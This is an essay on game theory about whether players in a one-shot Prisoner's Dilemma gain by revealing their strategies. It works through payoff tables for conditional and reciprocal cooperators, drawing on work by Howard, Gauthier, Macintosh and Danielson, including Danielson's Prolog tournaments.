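# Whether players in a Prisoner's Dilemma have reason to reveal their strategies

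## The Prisoner's Dilemma, conditional strategies and the question of disclosure

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game for two players in which each does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither acts selfishly than if both do. In the story behind the name, the police hold two suspects in separate cells. If one confesses while the other keeps silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other gets a long sentence. If both confess, both get medium sentences. If both keep silent, the court can convict them only of a minor offence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tried such a game on two colleagues at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the prisoners to explain it to an audience of psychologists.

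Game theorists call silence "cooperating" (with the other suspect) and confession "defecting", and they replace the prison sentences with numerical payoffs, with higher numbers being better. Each cell below gives Row's payoff first and Column's second.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard names: the temptation T = 3 for defecting on a cooperator, the reward R = 2 for mutual cooperation, the punishment P = 1 for mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff S = 0 for cooperating with a defector. Any numbers with T > R > P > S give the same game.

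One proposal for achieving mutual cooperation is that each player should cooperate on condition that the other does too. Two such players can cooperate safely if each knows how the other decides, but not if neither does. It therefore matters whether a player has reason to disclose its strategy, that is, to let the other see how it decides before either acts, or whether disclosure, like cooperation, is a favour each would rather receive than do.

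### Why defection wins in a single play

*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard 1988) uses these payoffs and gives three arguments for defecting. The most powerful is dominance. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Row does better by defecting in both cases, so Row doesn't need to predict Column's choice, and the same reasoning applies to Column. The second argument is that mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. The third is that defection follows from the maximin principle, the cautious rule of choosing the action with the best worst case, since defection guarantees at least 1 while cooperation may yield 0.

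So learning the other player's action doesn't help. If Row finds out before choosing that Column has cooperated, Row still defects and gets 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point with David Hume's two farmers, whose corn ripens on successive days. If the farmer whose corn ripens second helps his neighbour today, the neighbour will have his own harvest in by tomorrow and no reason to return the favour. So the farmer doesn't help, and both lose their harvests. Cooperation fails here even though the second mover sees what the first mover does. Information can make a difference only if it shows that the other player's action depends on one's own.

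### Metastrategies

An action is "cooperate" or "defect". A metastrategy is a rule that chooses an action according to what the player knows of the other player's rule. Nigel Howard (not the Howard just cited) gave the idea an early formal treatment, under the name of metagames, in his 1971 book *Paradoxes of Rationality*. *The Theory of Conflict Analysis* (Ille 2013) describes constructing a metagame by taking an ordinary game, picking a player, and replacing that player's strategies with functions. Each function assigns a response to every strategy the other player might choose.

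In the Prisoner's Dilemma each player has two actions, so there are four such functions: always cooperate, always defect, match the other's action, and do the opposite. If Column can choose any of these four and Row can only choose to cooperate or defect, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Match | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
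| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

This first step does not lead to cooperation. If Column matches, Row does best to cooperate, but then Column would do better to switch to "always defect" and get 3. The only equilibrium is still the one where Row defects, Column always defects, and each gets 1.

The result changes once Row can respond to Column's *rule*. Column has four rules, so Row has sixteen functions to choose from. Suppose Row picks "cooperate if Column's rule is to match, and otherwise defect", and Column's rule is to match. Both cooperate and get 2. If Column switched to "always defect", it would get 1, and under either remaining rule it would cooperate with a defector and get 0. Row can't gain by changing either, since Column would match a defection and Row would get 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium of the enlarged game, and Nigel Howard showed that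 the same holds at every higher level.

Robinson (1975), in *Critique and comment. Prisoner's Dilemma*, argued that metagame theory does not resolve the paradox, because both players still do better if both play irrationally. Nigel Howard (1976), in *Prisoner's dilemma*, described his own solution as descriptive, not normative, so it was not meant to prove that a rational player must cooperate. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium of the enlarged game, and the mathematics does not determine which player should do the matching and which should respond to the matcher.

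The more important gap for disclosure is that the metagame lists the available rules and their payoffs but does not specify how players learn each other's rules. A player can write down a rule of the form "cooperate if the other's rule is to match" without knowing anything about the opponent, but has to learn the opponent's rule to carry it out.

### The conditional cooperator

The metastrategy that matters most here is the conditional cooperator, which cooperates with players it knows will cooperate with it and defects against everyone else. The legal philosopher Lothar Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, credits it to David Gauthier, who built a theory of morality on it. Philipps also describes a stricter type, the reciprocal cooperator, which Peter Danielson, in *Artificial Morality*, proposed as an improvement. It cooperates only with players whose cooperation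 depends on its own, and so it exploits anyone who would cooperate regardless. The two rules differ in a single case:

| Other player's rule | Conditional cooperator | Reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | cooperates, gets 2 | defects, gets 3 |
| Match | cooperates, gets 2 | cooperates, gets 2 |
| Opposite | defects, gets 3 | defects, gets 3 |
| Always defect | defects, gets 1 | defects, gets 1 |

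The table leaves out what happens when two conditional cooperators meet. Each will cooperate if the other will, so their rules allow both to cooperate or both to defect. Philipps sees no difficulty, because either player can safely cooperate first and the other will follow. That is convincing when one player can go first, but less so when they move at the same time. For cases that the rules leave open, he suggests that two players with the same rule should cooperate by default. Both would welcome this, since each gets 2 instead of 1. Writing a program that reliably reaches this outcome is harder, and for now the examples will assume that two conditional cooperators who know each other's rules cooperate.

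What about an unknown player, one whose rule the conditional cooperator has neither seen nor recognised? Here it defects, and the maximin argument gives the simplest reason: defection guarantees at least 1, and cooperation may yield 0. It might look as though a more hopeful player would take the chance. But let p be the probability that the stranger cooperates, and suppose that the stranger, who can't see the player's rule either, will act the same way whatever that rule is. Cooperating then brings 2p on average. Defecting brings 3p + 1(1 − p), which is 1 + 2p. The gap is exactly 1 for every value of p, so even a player who is certain that the stranger will cooperate gains a point by defecting. (Certainty of that kind would satisfy the conditional cooperator's rule, and it would forgo the point. Mere hope does not satisfy it.)

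Two conditional cooperators who don't know each other's strategies therefore both defect. Each gets 1, but would have got 2 if both had known the other's strategy.

### Where the knowledge could come from

When the same players meet many times, their moves reveal a good deal about their strategies, whether or not they want to disclose them. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments around 1980 in which programs played each other some 200 times per match. The winner was Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. At the payoffs used here, two Tit for Tat players would earn 400 points each over 200 rounds, against 200 each for two constant defectors. Against a constant defector, Tit for Tat loses the first round, defects from then on and finishes with 199, so it gives up one point to find out what sort of opponent it faces.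 Axelrod attributed part of its success to clarity, meaning that opponents could easily work out what it was doing. Later results count against that explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in the rerun of 2004 and 2005 that stayed closest to his rules, Tit for Tat came fourteenth out of fifty and the two best programs were far more complicated. Moves also reveal only part of a rule. For example, Tit for Tat cannot tell apart any two opponents that never defect first, because it sees only cooperation from both. Still, repeated play lets players learn from earlier moves and respond in later rounds, including by punishing defection, which a single play does not allow.

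Some writers have argued that rational players already know all they need to know about each other, which would make disclosure superfluous. Anatol Rapoport argued in 1966 that two fully rational players in the same position must reach the same decision, just as two good students get the same answer to a sum. The only possible results are then 2 each or 1 each, so both should cooperate. The standard reply is that one player's choice does not cause the other's, so defection still dominates. Philosophers remain divided on this. Even if Rapoport is right, his argument covers only players who already know that they are alike, not strangers who might be following quite different rules.

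So in a single play between strangers, conditional cooperation requires somebody to reveal their rule. If only one player does, the other gains information and the revealer learns nothing. If the player who conceals can profit from that advantage, each would rather leave disclosure to the other, so neither discloses and both defect as before. The choice between revealing and concealing would then be a second Prisoner's Dilemma.

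### Four games that disclosure might be

Whether there is a second dilemma depends on the payoffs from revealing and concealing. Most of the question can be settled by finding a player's best reply if the other reveals and their best reply if the other conceals.

If the choice to disclose is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma, concealing is the best reply whether the other player reveals or conceals. The table at the beginning applies with the labels changed. Each player gets 2 if both reveal and 1 if neither does, while a lone revealer gets 0 and its partner gets 3. These payoffs are right only if a player who reveals then cooperates with a partner who has revealed nothing. That would happen if disclosure bound the player to cooperate, or if the disclosed strategy was unconditional cooperation. But a conditional cooperator defects against a partner it knows nothing about, which is a reason to doubt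 that its choice to disclose is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

**Chicken** is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other. The first to swerve loses face, and a collision is the worst result for both. The payoffs are ordered T > R > S > P, so mutual defection is worse than giving way alone, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| | Reveal | Conceal |
|---|---|---|
| **Reveal** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
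| **Conceal** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

In Chicken, the best reply is always the opposite of what the other player does. Philipps gives the example of two Dutch farmers behind one dike before a storm tide. Either can save the dike by working alone, but each would prefer the other to do the work, and if neither does, both are flooded. Disclosure would be a game of Chicken if one player's openness were enough to spare both the worst outcome, and if that player bore the burden of it. Philipps adds that promises are the best way to persuade a partner in a Prisoner's Dilemma, while threats work better in Chicken. If disclosure were a game of Chicken, a player who could credibly threaten to stay silent would push the other into revealing their strategy.

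The **stag hunt** comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone.

| | Reveal | Conceal |
|---|---|---|
| **Reveal** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Conceal** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose that both players do best when both reveal, and that revealing alone harms the revealer and brings the other player nothing extra. Each player's best reply is then to do what the other does. Say a player gets 2 if both reveal, 0 if it reveals alone and 1 if it conceals. If p is the probability that the other player reveals, revealing is worth 2p on average and concealing is worth 1, so a player should reveal if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so. Both revealing and both concealing are equilibria, so two players who would much prefer that both reveal may still conceal because each doubts the other.

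In **pure coordination**, the players always get the same payoff and only have to match their choices. Suppose two conditional cooperators both want to disclose their strategies and can use either of two formats, but each can read only the format it uses. If they pick the same format, they recognise each other, cooperate and get 2 each. If they pick different formats, neither recognises the other and they get 1 each.

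| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| **Format A** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Format B** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is a benign coordination problem because the players want the same outcome and the only risk is that they fail to match. They could solve it by agreeing on a format beforehand, since neither would gain by breaking the agreement.

In the remaining combination, revealing is the best reply whatever the other player does. Howard gives such a table for cooperation between relatives, where each player receives the sum of the two original payoffs, which is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if only one does, and 2 if neither does. Cooperation then dominates, and he comments that "there is no problem". If the payoffs for disclosure were ranked the same way, each player would reveal out of self-interest, without needing a promise from the other or confidence in what the other will do.

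## Two conditional cooperators who can prove their strategies

Suppose two conditional cooperators are about to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and neither knows how the other decides. Before acting, both choose at the same time whether to reveal their decision rule or conceal it. A player who reveals its rule also supplies proof that the other can check. Each player then reads whatever the other has revealed and cooperates or defects. Assume for now that revealing a rule does not itself reduce a player's payoff.

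The argument that both should reveal goes like this:

1. A conditional cooperator cooperates with a player it knows will cooperate with it, and defects against everyone else, including any unknown player.
2. A player who reveals its rule lets the other player read and check it, and cannot act on a different rule afterwards.
3. Two conditional cooperators who know each other's rules both cooperate.
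4. A player has reason to choose an option that never pays less than the alternative and sometimes pays more.

Conclusion: each of two conditional cooperators has reason, out of self-interest alone, to reveal its rule.

### The payoffs from revealing and concealing

If both reveal their strategies, each learns that the other is a conditional cooperator, so both cooperate and get 2 each. If both conceal them, neither knows the other's strategy, so both defect and get 1 each.

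If only Row reveals, Row knows nothing about Column and so defects. Column has read Row's rule and can work out that Row will defect, so Column defects too, and each gets 1. The same happens if only Column reveals.

| | Column reveals | Column conceals |
|---|---|---|
| **Row reveals** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Row conceals** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

A lone defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets 3 because the other player cooperates, but a lone concealer has no cooperator to take advantage of. If Column conceals its rule, Row defects, whereas Row would have cooperated if Column had revealed it. Column knows more than Row, but it learns only that Row is about to defect, and its best reply is to defect too. The lone concealer therefore gets 1 instead of the 2 it would have got by revealing, so there is no temptation to conceal.

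Column doesn't exploit Row, either. Row's rule, which Column can now read, is to defect against players who, like Column, have revealed nothing. Row therefore gets 1, the same as it would have got by concealing its rule. An unconditional cooperator that revealed its rule would get 0 if its partner then defected.

Players don't have to defect against every unknown player to remove the incentive to conceal, but they do have to defect at least half the time. Suppose that each player cooperates with an unknown player with probability h, and that a lone concealer, having read this rule, defects. The concealer then gets 3h + 1(1 − h), or 1 + 2h, which exceeds the 2 it would get by revealing if h is above one half. If h is 0.75, for example, the players get 2 each if both reveal and 1.75 each if neither does, while a lone concealer gets 2.5 and a lone revealer 0.25. Those payoffs are in the order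 T > R > P > S, so disclosure is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma. If h is only 0.25, a lone concealer gets 1.5 and so gains nothing by concealing. Revealing still carries some risk, because a lone revealer gets 0.75, while both players would get 1.25 if neither revealed. The second dilemma therefore arises from cooperating with unknown players too often, and a player who always defects against them doesn't face it.

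### Weak dominance and the equilibrium that remains

Defection strictly dominates cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it scores higher whatever the other player does. In the disclosure game, revealing weakly dominates concealing, meaning that it never scores lower and sometimes scores higher. Revealing gains a player a point if the other player also reveals and makes no difference if the other player conceals.

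The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes "weak" Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which some payoffs tie and defection dominates only weakly, and comments that defecting still seems rational there. The same reasoning favours revealing in the disclosure game. But the disclosure game isn't even a weak Prisoner's Dilemma, which would require a lone concealer to get at least as much as each player gets when both reveal. The lone concealer gets 1, while players who both reveal get 2 each.

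There are two equilibria. If both reveal, a player who switches to concealing drops from 2 to 1, which makes this a strict equilibrium: each player would do worse by changing alone. If both conceal, a player who switches to revealing still gets 1. Neither gains by changing, so mutual concealment counts as an equilibrium, but only a weak one, because neither loses by changing either. (If one reveals and the other conceals, the concealer would gain a point by revealing, so that is not an equilibrium.)

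Mutual concealment is only a weak equilibrium. If the other player reveals with probability p, revealing has an expected payoff of 2p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + p, and concealing has a payoff of 1. Even a one per cent chance that the other player will reveal makes revealing better, by 1.01 to 1. Both players can keep concealing only if each is certain that the other will, and even then each is indifferent between concealing and revealing.

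The table shows what happens when two conditional cooperators meet, but the players can't be sure that they are in that situation. If each knew that the other was a conditional cooperator, they would learn nothing from disclosure, and both could cooperate straight away. When disclosure is free, this uncertainty barely weakens the argument. A conditional cooperator facing a constant defector gets 1 whether or not it reveals its rule. Revealing therefore still never leaves it worse off, and it gains a point if the other player is a conditional cooperator who also reveals.

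### When revealing has a cost

The gain from revealing is p, the probability that the other player reveals too. If p is small, a small drawback could cancel the gain. A player might have to pay somebody to certify its rule, or let the other side read material that it would rather keep private. These drawbacks will vary between players. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that firms and countries may have to deliberate in public before they act, which may make them more transparent than individual people. Such players would need to do less to prove their strategies.

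Suppose revealing lowers a player's payoff by c, where c is between 0 and 1, whatever the other player does.

| | Column reveals | Column conceals |
|---|---|---|
| **Row reveals** | 2 − c, 2 − c | 1 − c, 1 |
| **Row conceals** | 1, 1 − c | 1, 1 |

Revealing no longer dominates, even weakly, because a player who reveals alone now gets 1 − c, which is less than the 1 from concealing. Concealing doesn't dominate either, because if both reveal, each gets 2 − c, which is still more than 1. The game is now a stag hunt, so each player does best to match the other. If a player thinks the other will reveal with probability p, revealing is worth 1 + p − c on average and concealing is worth 1, so the player should reveal if p is greater than c.

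| | c = 0.2 | c = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Each player's payoff if both reveal | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Payoff from revealing alone | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Payoff from concealing | 1 | 1 |
| Revealing pays if the chance that the other reveals is above | 20% | 70% |
| Average payoff from revealing if that chance is 50% | 1.3 | 0.8 |

When c is 0.2, a player should reveal even if fairly doubtful that the other will. When c is 0.7, a player who thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will reveal should conceal, since revealing would bring 0.9 on average. Row should also conceal if Row suspects that Column is only 60% confident that Row will reveal, because Row should then expect Column to conceal. If both conceal, each gets 1, although each would have got 1.3 if both had revealed.

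The Stanford Encyclopedia considers the principle that a player with no idea how likely the other is to reveal should treat revealing and concealing as equally likely. In a stag hunt, that favours the safe option, which here is concealing, whenever T + P is greater than R + S. T and P are both 1, R is 2 − c and S is 1 − c, so the condition is 2 > 3 − 2c, which holds when c is above 0.5. Game theorists would therefore call revealing "risk-dominant" when c is 0.2 and concealing risk-dominant when c is 0.7.

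A player who followed the maximin principle would be even more cautious. It would conceal whenever c is above zero, because its worst result is 1 − c if it reveals and 1 if it conceals. The conditional cooperator's defection against strangers doesn't commit it to maximin, because defecting also gives it a higher score on average. Concealing has no such general advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that maximin makes most sense when the opponent is trying to keep one's score down, whereas a partner in a stag hunt may be happy to see one do well.

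Revealing may reduce the two players' payoffs by different amounts. If it takes 0.2 from Row's payoff and 0.7 from Column's, both still do best when both reveal, with Row getting 1.8 and Column 1.3. Reaching that outcome is harder, because Column needs to be more than 70% sure that Row will reveal, and Row may doubt that Column is that sure.

A cost of this kind cannot turn disclosure into a Prisoner's Dilemma, however high it is. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone concealer would get more than each player gets when both reveal, so 1 would have to be more than 2 − c, and c would have to be above 1. But each player would also have to get more when both reveal than when both conceal, and for that c would have to be below 1. When c is above 1, neither player should reveal, and neither has reason to regret concealing, because c is more than each would gain from cooperation.

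### Revealing in turn

The players can remove the doubt about each other's choice by revealing one after the other. Suppose Row decides first, and Column sees whether Row has revealed before deciding. Game theorists solve such games by backward induction, working out the last decision first and then what the earlier player should do given that decision.

- If Row has revealed, Column gets 2 − c by revealing and 1 by concealing. Since c is below 1, Column reveals.
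- If Row has concealed, Column gets 1 − c by revealing and 1 by concealing, so Column conceals.
- Row can foresee both replies. Revealing will bring it 2 − c and concealing will bring it 1, so Row reveals, and Column then does the same.

This works whether revealing takes 0.7 or 0.2 off a player's payoff. At 0.7, two players choosing at the same time would each need to be 70% sure that the other will reveal before taking the risk. When they choose in turn, neither has to guess, because Column has seen Row's rule and Row knows what Column will then want to do. If revealing takes nothing off the payoff, Column has no preference between its two options after Row has concealed, but Row gets 1 either way, so the outcome is the same.

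Column might plan to conceal its strategy regardless of what Row does. If Row expected this, Row's best reply would be to conceal too, and these plans would form a Nash equilibrium. But Row has no reason to expect it, because once Row has revealed, Column would lose 1 − c by sticking to the plan. Game theorists exclude such equilibria by requiring each plan to be a best reply at every point the game could reach, including points the plans never lead to. They call equilibria that meet this requirement "subgame perfect". If c is above zero, the only subgame perfect equilibrium here is the one in which Row reveals and Column reveals in response.

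Taking turns did not help Hume's two farmers, because the second had nothing to gain by returning the favour. In the disclosure game, the second player gains by following, because following brings about the cooperation it wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia draws the same contrast between the underlying games, explaining that a Prisoner's Dilemma remains a dilemma when the players move in turn, while a stag hunt becomes easy.

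Backward induction requires Row to know that Column is a conditional cooperator, or at least to think it likely. Let q be the probability that it is, and suppose that otherwise it is a constant defector. By going first, Row loses c for certain and gains a point with probability q, so going first is worth 1 + q − c. Never revealing is worth 1, so going first is better than that if q is greater than c. Waiting would be slightly better still if the other player were sure to go first, because Row could then avoid losing c whenever the other player revealed nothing. With q at 0.5 and c at 0.2, going first is worth 1.3 and following is worth 1.4. So if nothing fixes the order, each would like the other to begin, and the situation slightly resembles Chicken. But waiting gains only 0.1, and a player who thinks the other will never begin should go first.

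### Where the argument comes from

The argument grew out of a debate about David Gauthier's defense of conditional cooperation in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Gauthier assumed that others could detect a player's disposition to some extent. In *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Macintosh (1991) comes close to asking whether a player should make its disposition visible. He divides the dilemma into two questions, whether a player should credibly guarantee that it will return cooperation and whether a player that has done so should then cooperate.

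In Macintosh's version of the game, the players show their intentions in turn before choosing their actions. The second to act needn't know what the first has done, so long as both know what each intended. The payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 1. A player who gives a guarantee gets 3 with a like-minded partner and 2 with a constant defector, and would have got 2 without it. Macintosh writes, "You are safe from victimization by habitual Defectors", because the guarantee doesn't oblige a player to cooperate with them. The player he describes would exploit an unconditional cooperator, and so is what Danielson calls a reciprocal cooperator.

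For Macintosh, giving the guarantee means both acquiring the disposition and showing it, so he is asking whether a player should become a visible conditional cooperator. The disclosure argument concerns only whether players who already have the rule should let others see it.

Macintosh finds the second question harder, and it bears on the premise that a revealed rule binds. With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player whose partner is going to cooperate could drop its rule at the last moment, defect, and get 3 instead of 2. If both players can do this, both can foresee it, and they will defect and get 1 each, less whatever they spent on revealing. Macintosh brings this objection against Gauthier. An irrevocable disposition would solve the practical problem, but he argues that the player would then be forced to cooperate rather than cooperating rationally. His own solution is for players to change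 what they want, so that they prefer to cooperate with the right sort of partner. He concedes that it is unclear whether people have that much control over their wants.

The payoffs in the disclosure game are the same whether a player follows its rule freely or because it has no choice, as long as the other player can count on it to follow the rule.

The word "metastrategy" and the interest in what players can communicate suggest Peter Danielson's work. *The Moral and Ethical Significance of TIT FOR TAT* (Danielson 1986) is about repeated play. *The Visible Hand of Morality* (Danielson 1988), a review of Gauthier's book, is closer to the present question. In it, Danielson uses "meta-strategy" for the part of a player's rule that responds to the other player's choice or rule, and acknowledges a debt to Nigel Howard. He also proposes a tournament for the single-play game, with players who are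 partly transparent to each other, and expects that "questions of communication would become central".

The same review offers support for the premise that two conditional cooperators who know each other's rules will cooperate. Macintosh raises a difficulty that he takes from Richmond Campbell and calls the circularity problem. If each player cooperates only if the other is disposed to cooperate, there may be nothing to make either of them cooperate in the first place. Danielson's answer is a rule called "selfsame cooperation", which he wrote in the programming language Prolog. Al cooperates with anyone who is committed to selfsame cooperation with Al, and Betty cooperates with anyone who is committed to it with Betty. Al's program only has to check whether Betty's program contains the commitment. It doesn't have to run her program to find out what she will do, which would involve running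 his own, and so on without end. Since both programs contain the commitment, both players cooperate.

Danielson's 1992 book *Artificial Morality* has a chapter on conditional cooperation and another titled "Information and Its Costs", and its abstract describes him as promoting "communication, testing and copying of principles". But the players in the book's moral version of the dilemma, as Philipps describes it, know each other's strategies from the outset, so they don't have to decide whether to reveal them. The numbered argument is best read as a reconstruction that puts Danielson's players into a situation much like Macintosh's and adds the choice between revealing and concealing.

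### What the argument assumes

The derivation depends on six assumptions.

- Players defect against anyone they know nothing about. If they gave strangers the benefit of the doubt more often than not, concealing would pay.
- Each player can verify what the other reveals. Paul Viminitz objected to Danielson that an agent might seem transparent while holding back a treacherous part of its rule. MacDonald (1996) replied that Danielson claimed only that agents could cooperate if they were transparent, and that his programs are unable to misreport their rules, much as an elephant can't pass for a mouse when somebody examines it. That is a fair defence of Danielson, but it leaves open which real agents meet the condition, and what happens when false reports are possible.
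- A revealed rule binds the player, at least until both have acted.
- Each player can read the other's rule and recognise it as a reason to cooperate. Howard describes programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, so that a few extra spaces in one line are enough to make two otherwise identical programs defect against each other. Both could reveal everything and still get 1 each.
- Revealing costs less than the 1 point that cooperation adds. If the players choose at the same time, each must also think that the probability of the other's revealing is greater than the cost.
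- The players agree on what counts as cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma there is one cooperative action and an equal reward for taking it. If the players could divide the gains in several ways, each might insist on different terms, and two conditional cooperators could then understand each other's rules perfectly and still both defect.

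## Populations that also contain defectors and trusting players

A player deciding whether to reveal its strategy usually can't assume that its partner is a conditional cooperator. The partner might defect against everybody or cooperate with everybody. Danielson studied these mixed populations in the computer tournaments of his 1992 book, and we can use his types of player to work out who has reason to reveal a strategy.

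### Danielson's tournaments

Danielson wrote his players as programs in Prolog, a language in which the programmer states rules and the computer derives what follows from them. *Rational Choice for Machines* (1997), a critical notice of the book, quotes his remark that Prolog goes a long way towards an "automatic argument testing machine". Two players meet only once, and each knows the other's rule before it acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a program can contain lines that let other programs read and execute it, so each player can base its move on how the other would respond. According to Philipps, the strategies then evolve on Darwinian principles.

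In these tournaments, unlike Axelrod's, each pair of players plays only one round. Danielson regarded cooperation in repeated play as selfish, since a player who cooperates now to profit later isn't giving anything up. To show that morality can benefit a player, he needed a dilemma with no later rounds. The critical notice quotes him as saying that "if one-shot games did not exist, moral theorists would need to invent them".

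Besides conditional and reciprocal cooperators, these populations contain two simpler types. An **unconditional cooperator** cooperates with everyone, including players it knows will defect, and a **defector** defects against everyone.

Philipps illustrates the difference between conditional and reciprocal cooperators with two merchants. The conditional cooperator always sells at a fair price but won't give its goods away. The reciprocal cooperator sells at a fair price only to customers who bargain.

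When all the rules are visible, the reciprocal merchant earns one point more than the conditional merchant against unconditional cooperators and the same against everyone else. But the Stanford Encyclopedia cautions that "success" is vague in such tournaments, because there is no complete list of programs that a player might meet. Some pairs of programs can't finish a game. For example, two programs that each try to predict the other's move and do the opposite may loop forever. In his 1988 review of Gauthier, Danielson wrote that the reciprocal cooperator had yet to face the "unexpected deviousness" that a tournament brings out.

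### Which types gain by revealing their strategies

Now suppose that Danielson's players can choose whether to let others read their rules, and that one of them meets a partner whose rule it can read. The partner is either a conditional or a reciprocal cooperator, and it defects against unknown players. The table gives the payoff to each type of player.

| Type of player | Conditional partner: reveals | Conditional partner: conceals | Reciprocal partner: reveals | Reciprocal partner: conceals |
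|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional cooperator | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Defector | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Conditional and reciprocal cooperators gain a point by revealing their strategies, whichever partner they meet. A defector gets 1 whether or not it reveals its own, because both partners defect against it even when they don't recognise it.

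The unconditional cooperator has the most to gain from revealing its rule to a conditional partner. It gets 0 if it conceals the rule, because the partner defects, and 2 if it reveals the rule, because the partner then knows it will cooperate and cooperates too. Revealing the rule doesn't help against a reciprocal partner, which defects against strangers out of caution and against known unconditional cooperators because they will cooperate anyway.

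The partner doesn't always benefit when a player reveals its strategy. A conditional cooperator gets 3 from an unconditional cooperator it doesn't recognise but only 2 from one it does, so it would be a point better off if unconditional cooperators didn't reveal their rule. This doesn't affect its reasons for revealing its own rule, since an unconditional cooperator cooperates with it regardless.

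The two-player argument therefore still holds when the population includes other types. Revealing never lowers a conditional cooperator's score unless players lose points for the act of revealing, in which case the proportions of each type matter. If only a tenth of the population are conditional or reciprocal cooperators, and all of them reveal, the average gain from revealing is 0.1. A player who would lose more than that by revealing does better to conceal.

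Suppose revealing takes no resources and little effort, and the cautious members of a population are all conditional cooperators. Every type except the defector then gains by revealing, so a player who conceals is probably a defector. This gives others a further reason to defect against unknown players. The inference is weaker where revealing takes substantial resources, since some conditional cooperators will then conceal too. It is also weaker where the cautious players are reciprocal cooperators, because unconditional cooperators then have no reason to reveal.

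### What happens if players trust strangers

These results assume that conditional and reciprocal cooperators defect against players they know nothing about. Suppose instead that a share q of the population cooperates with unknown players and the rest defect, but that everyone cooperates with a player who reveals that it is a conditional cooperator.

The calculation is the same as for two players who sometimes trust strangers. A concealed defector averages 1 + 2q and a revealed conditional cooperator gets 2, so a player does better by concealing their strategy when q is above one half.

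| Share that trusts strangers (q) | Concealed defector | Concealed conditional cooperator that keeps to its rule | Revealed conditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2 |

The third column shows that a conditional cooperator doesn't gain from concealment alone. If it conceals its rule but keeps following it, it will cooperate with partners that it can see are going to cooperate. It gets 2 from them and 1 from everyone else, for an average of 1 + q, which is never more than 2. To gain, it would also have to become a defector. A reciprocal cooperator could gain from concealment without changing its rule, because a trusting player cooperates with strangers whatever those strangers do. The reciprocal cooperator would exploit trusting players and average 1 + 2q, the same as a concealed defector.

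Defectors in the population lower the threshold. Suppose 20% of players defect against everyone. A revealed conditional cooperator then averages 1.8, and a concealed defector averages more than that when q is above 0.4. This threshold is still half of the remaining 80%, so in general concealing does better when more than half of the players who would cooperate with a revealed conditional cooperator would also cooperate with a stranger.

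Trust can also give unconditional cooperators a reason to conceal their strategies. If a reciprocal cooperator cooperates with players whose strategies it doesn't know, an unconditional cooperator gets 2 from it by concealing and 0 by revealing, because the reciprocal cooperator defects against players it knows will cooperate regardless.

The argument for disclosure therefore depends on players being cautious towards strangers. Revealing a strategy is worthwhile only if it brings cooperation that the partner would otherwise withhold. When most partners cooperate with strangers, a defector can exploit them without revealing anything.

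When two conditional cooperators can't reveal their rules, caution makes them miss the gains from cooperating. But self-interest alone would make players cautious, since defecting against a stranger always scores a point more than cooperating. A high value of q would have to come from people who cooperate with strangers out of kindness or habit, or because they mistakenly think their own choice will affect a stranger's.

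Some evidence suggests that cooperation with no expectation of return is rare. In an experiment reported in *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience*, participants played Prisoner's Dilemmas and stated what they expected their partners to do. In single plays, less altruistic participants cooperated while expecting defection in only 1.5% of their decisions, and more altruistic participants did so in 2.8%. In repeated play the figure stayed below 6% for both groups. In a separate task, the more altruistic participants had been willing to give away an average of 4 euros out of 10, but cooperating with a defector would have cost them all 10.

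These figures suggest that there are few unconditional cooperators, but they don't provide an estimate of q. Someone who cooperates with a stranger in the hope that the stranger will cooperate too isn't an unconditional cooperator by the experiment's measure, but a concealed defector can exploit that person just as easily. A population could contain almost no unconditional cooperators and still have enough hopeful cooperators for defectors to benefit from concealing their strategies.

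### Whether reciprocal cooperators are moral monsters

The reciprocal cooperator gets its advantage by exploiting players who have done nothing wrong. In *Moral Artifice*, a reply to Danielson's review of his book, Gauthier (1988) called this player a "moral monster", according to Philipps. Danielson took the charge seriously enough to title a chapter of his own book "A Moral Monster?".

Danielson's answer, as Philipps presents it, concerns the population as a whole. Conditional cooperators support unconditional cooperators by cooperating with them. Defectors prey on unconditional cooperators, so conditional cooperators indirectly support defectors too. Reciprocal cooperators would drive out both unconditional cooperators and defectors. Philipps illustrates this with Gauthier's example of a farmer who kills all the rabbits in his fields so that the foxes will have nothing to eat.

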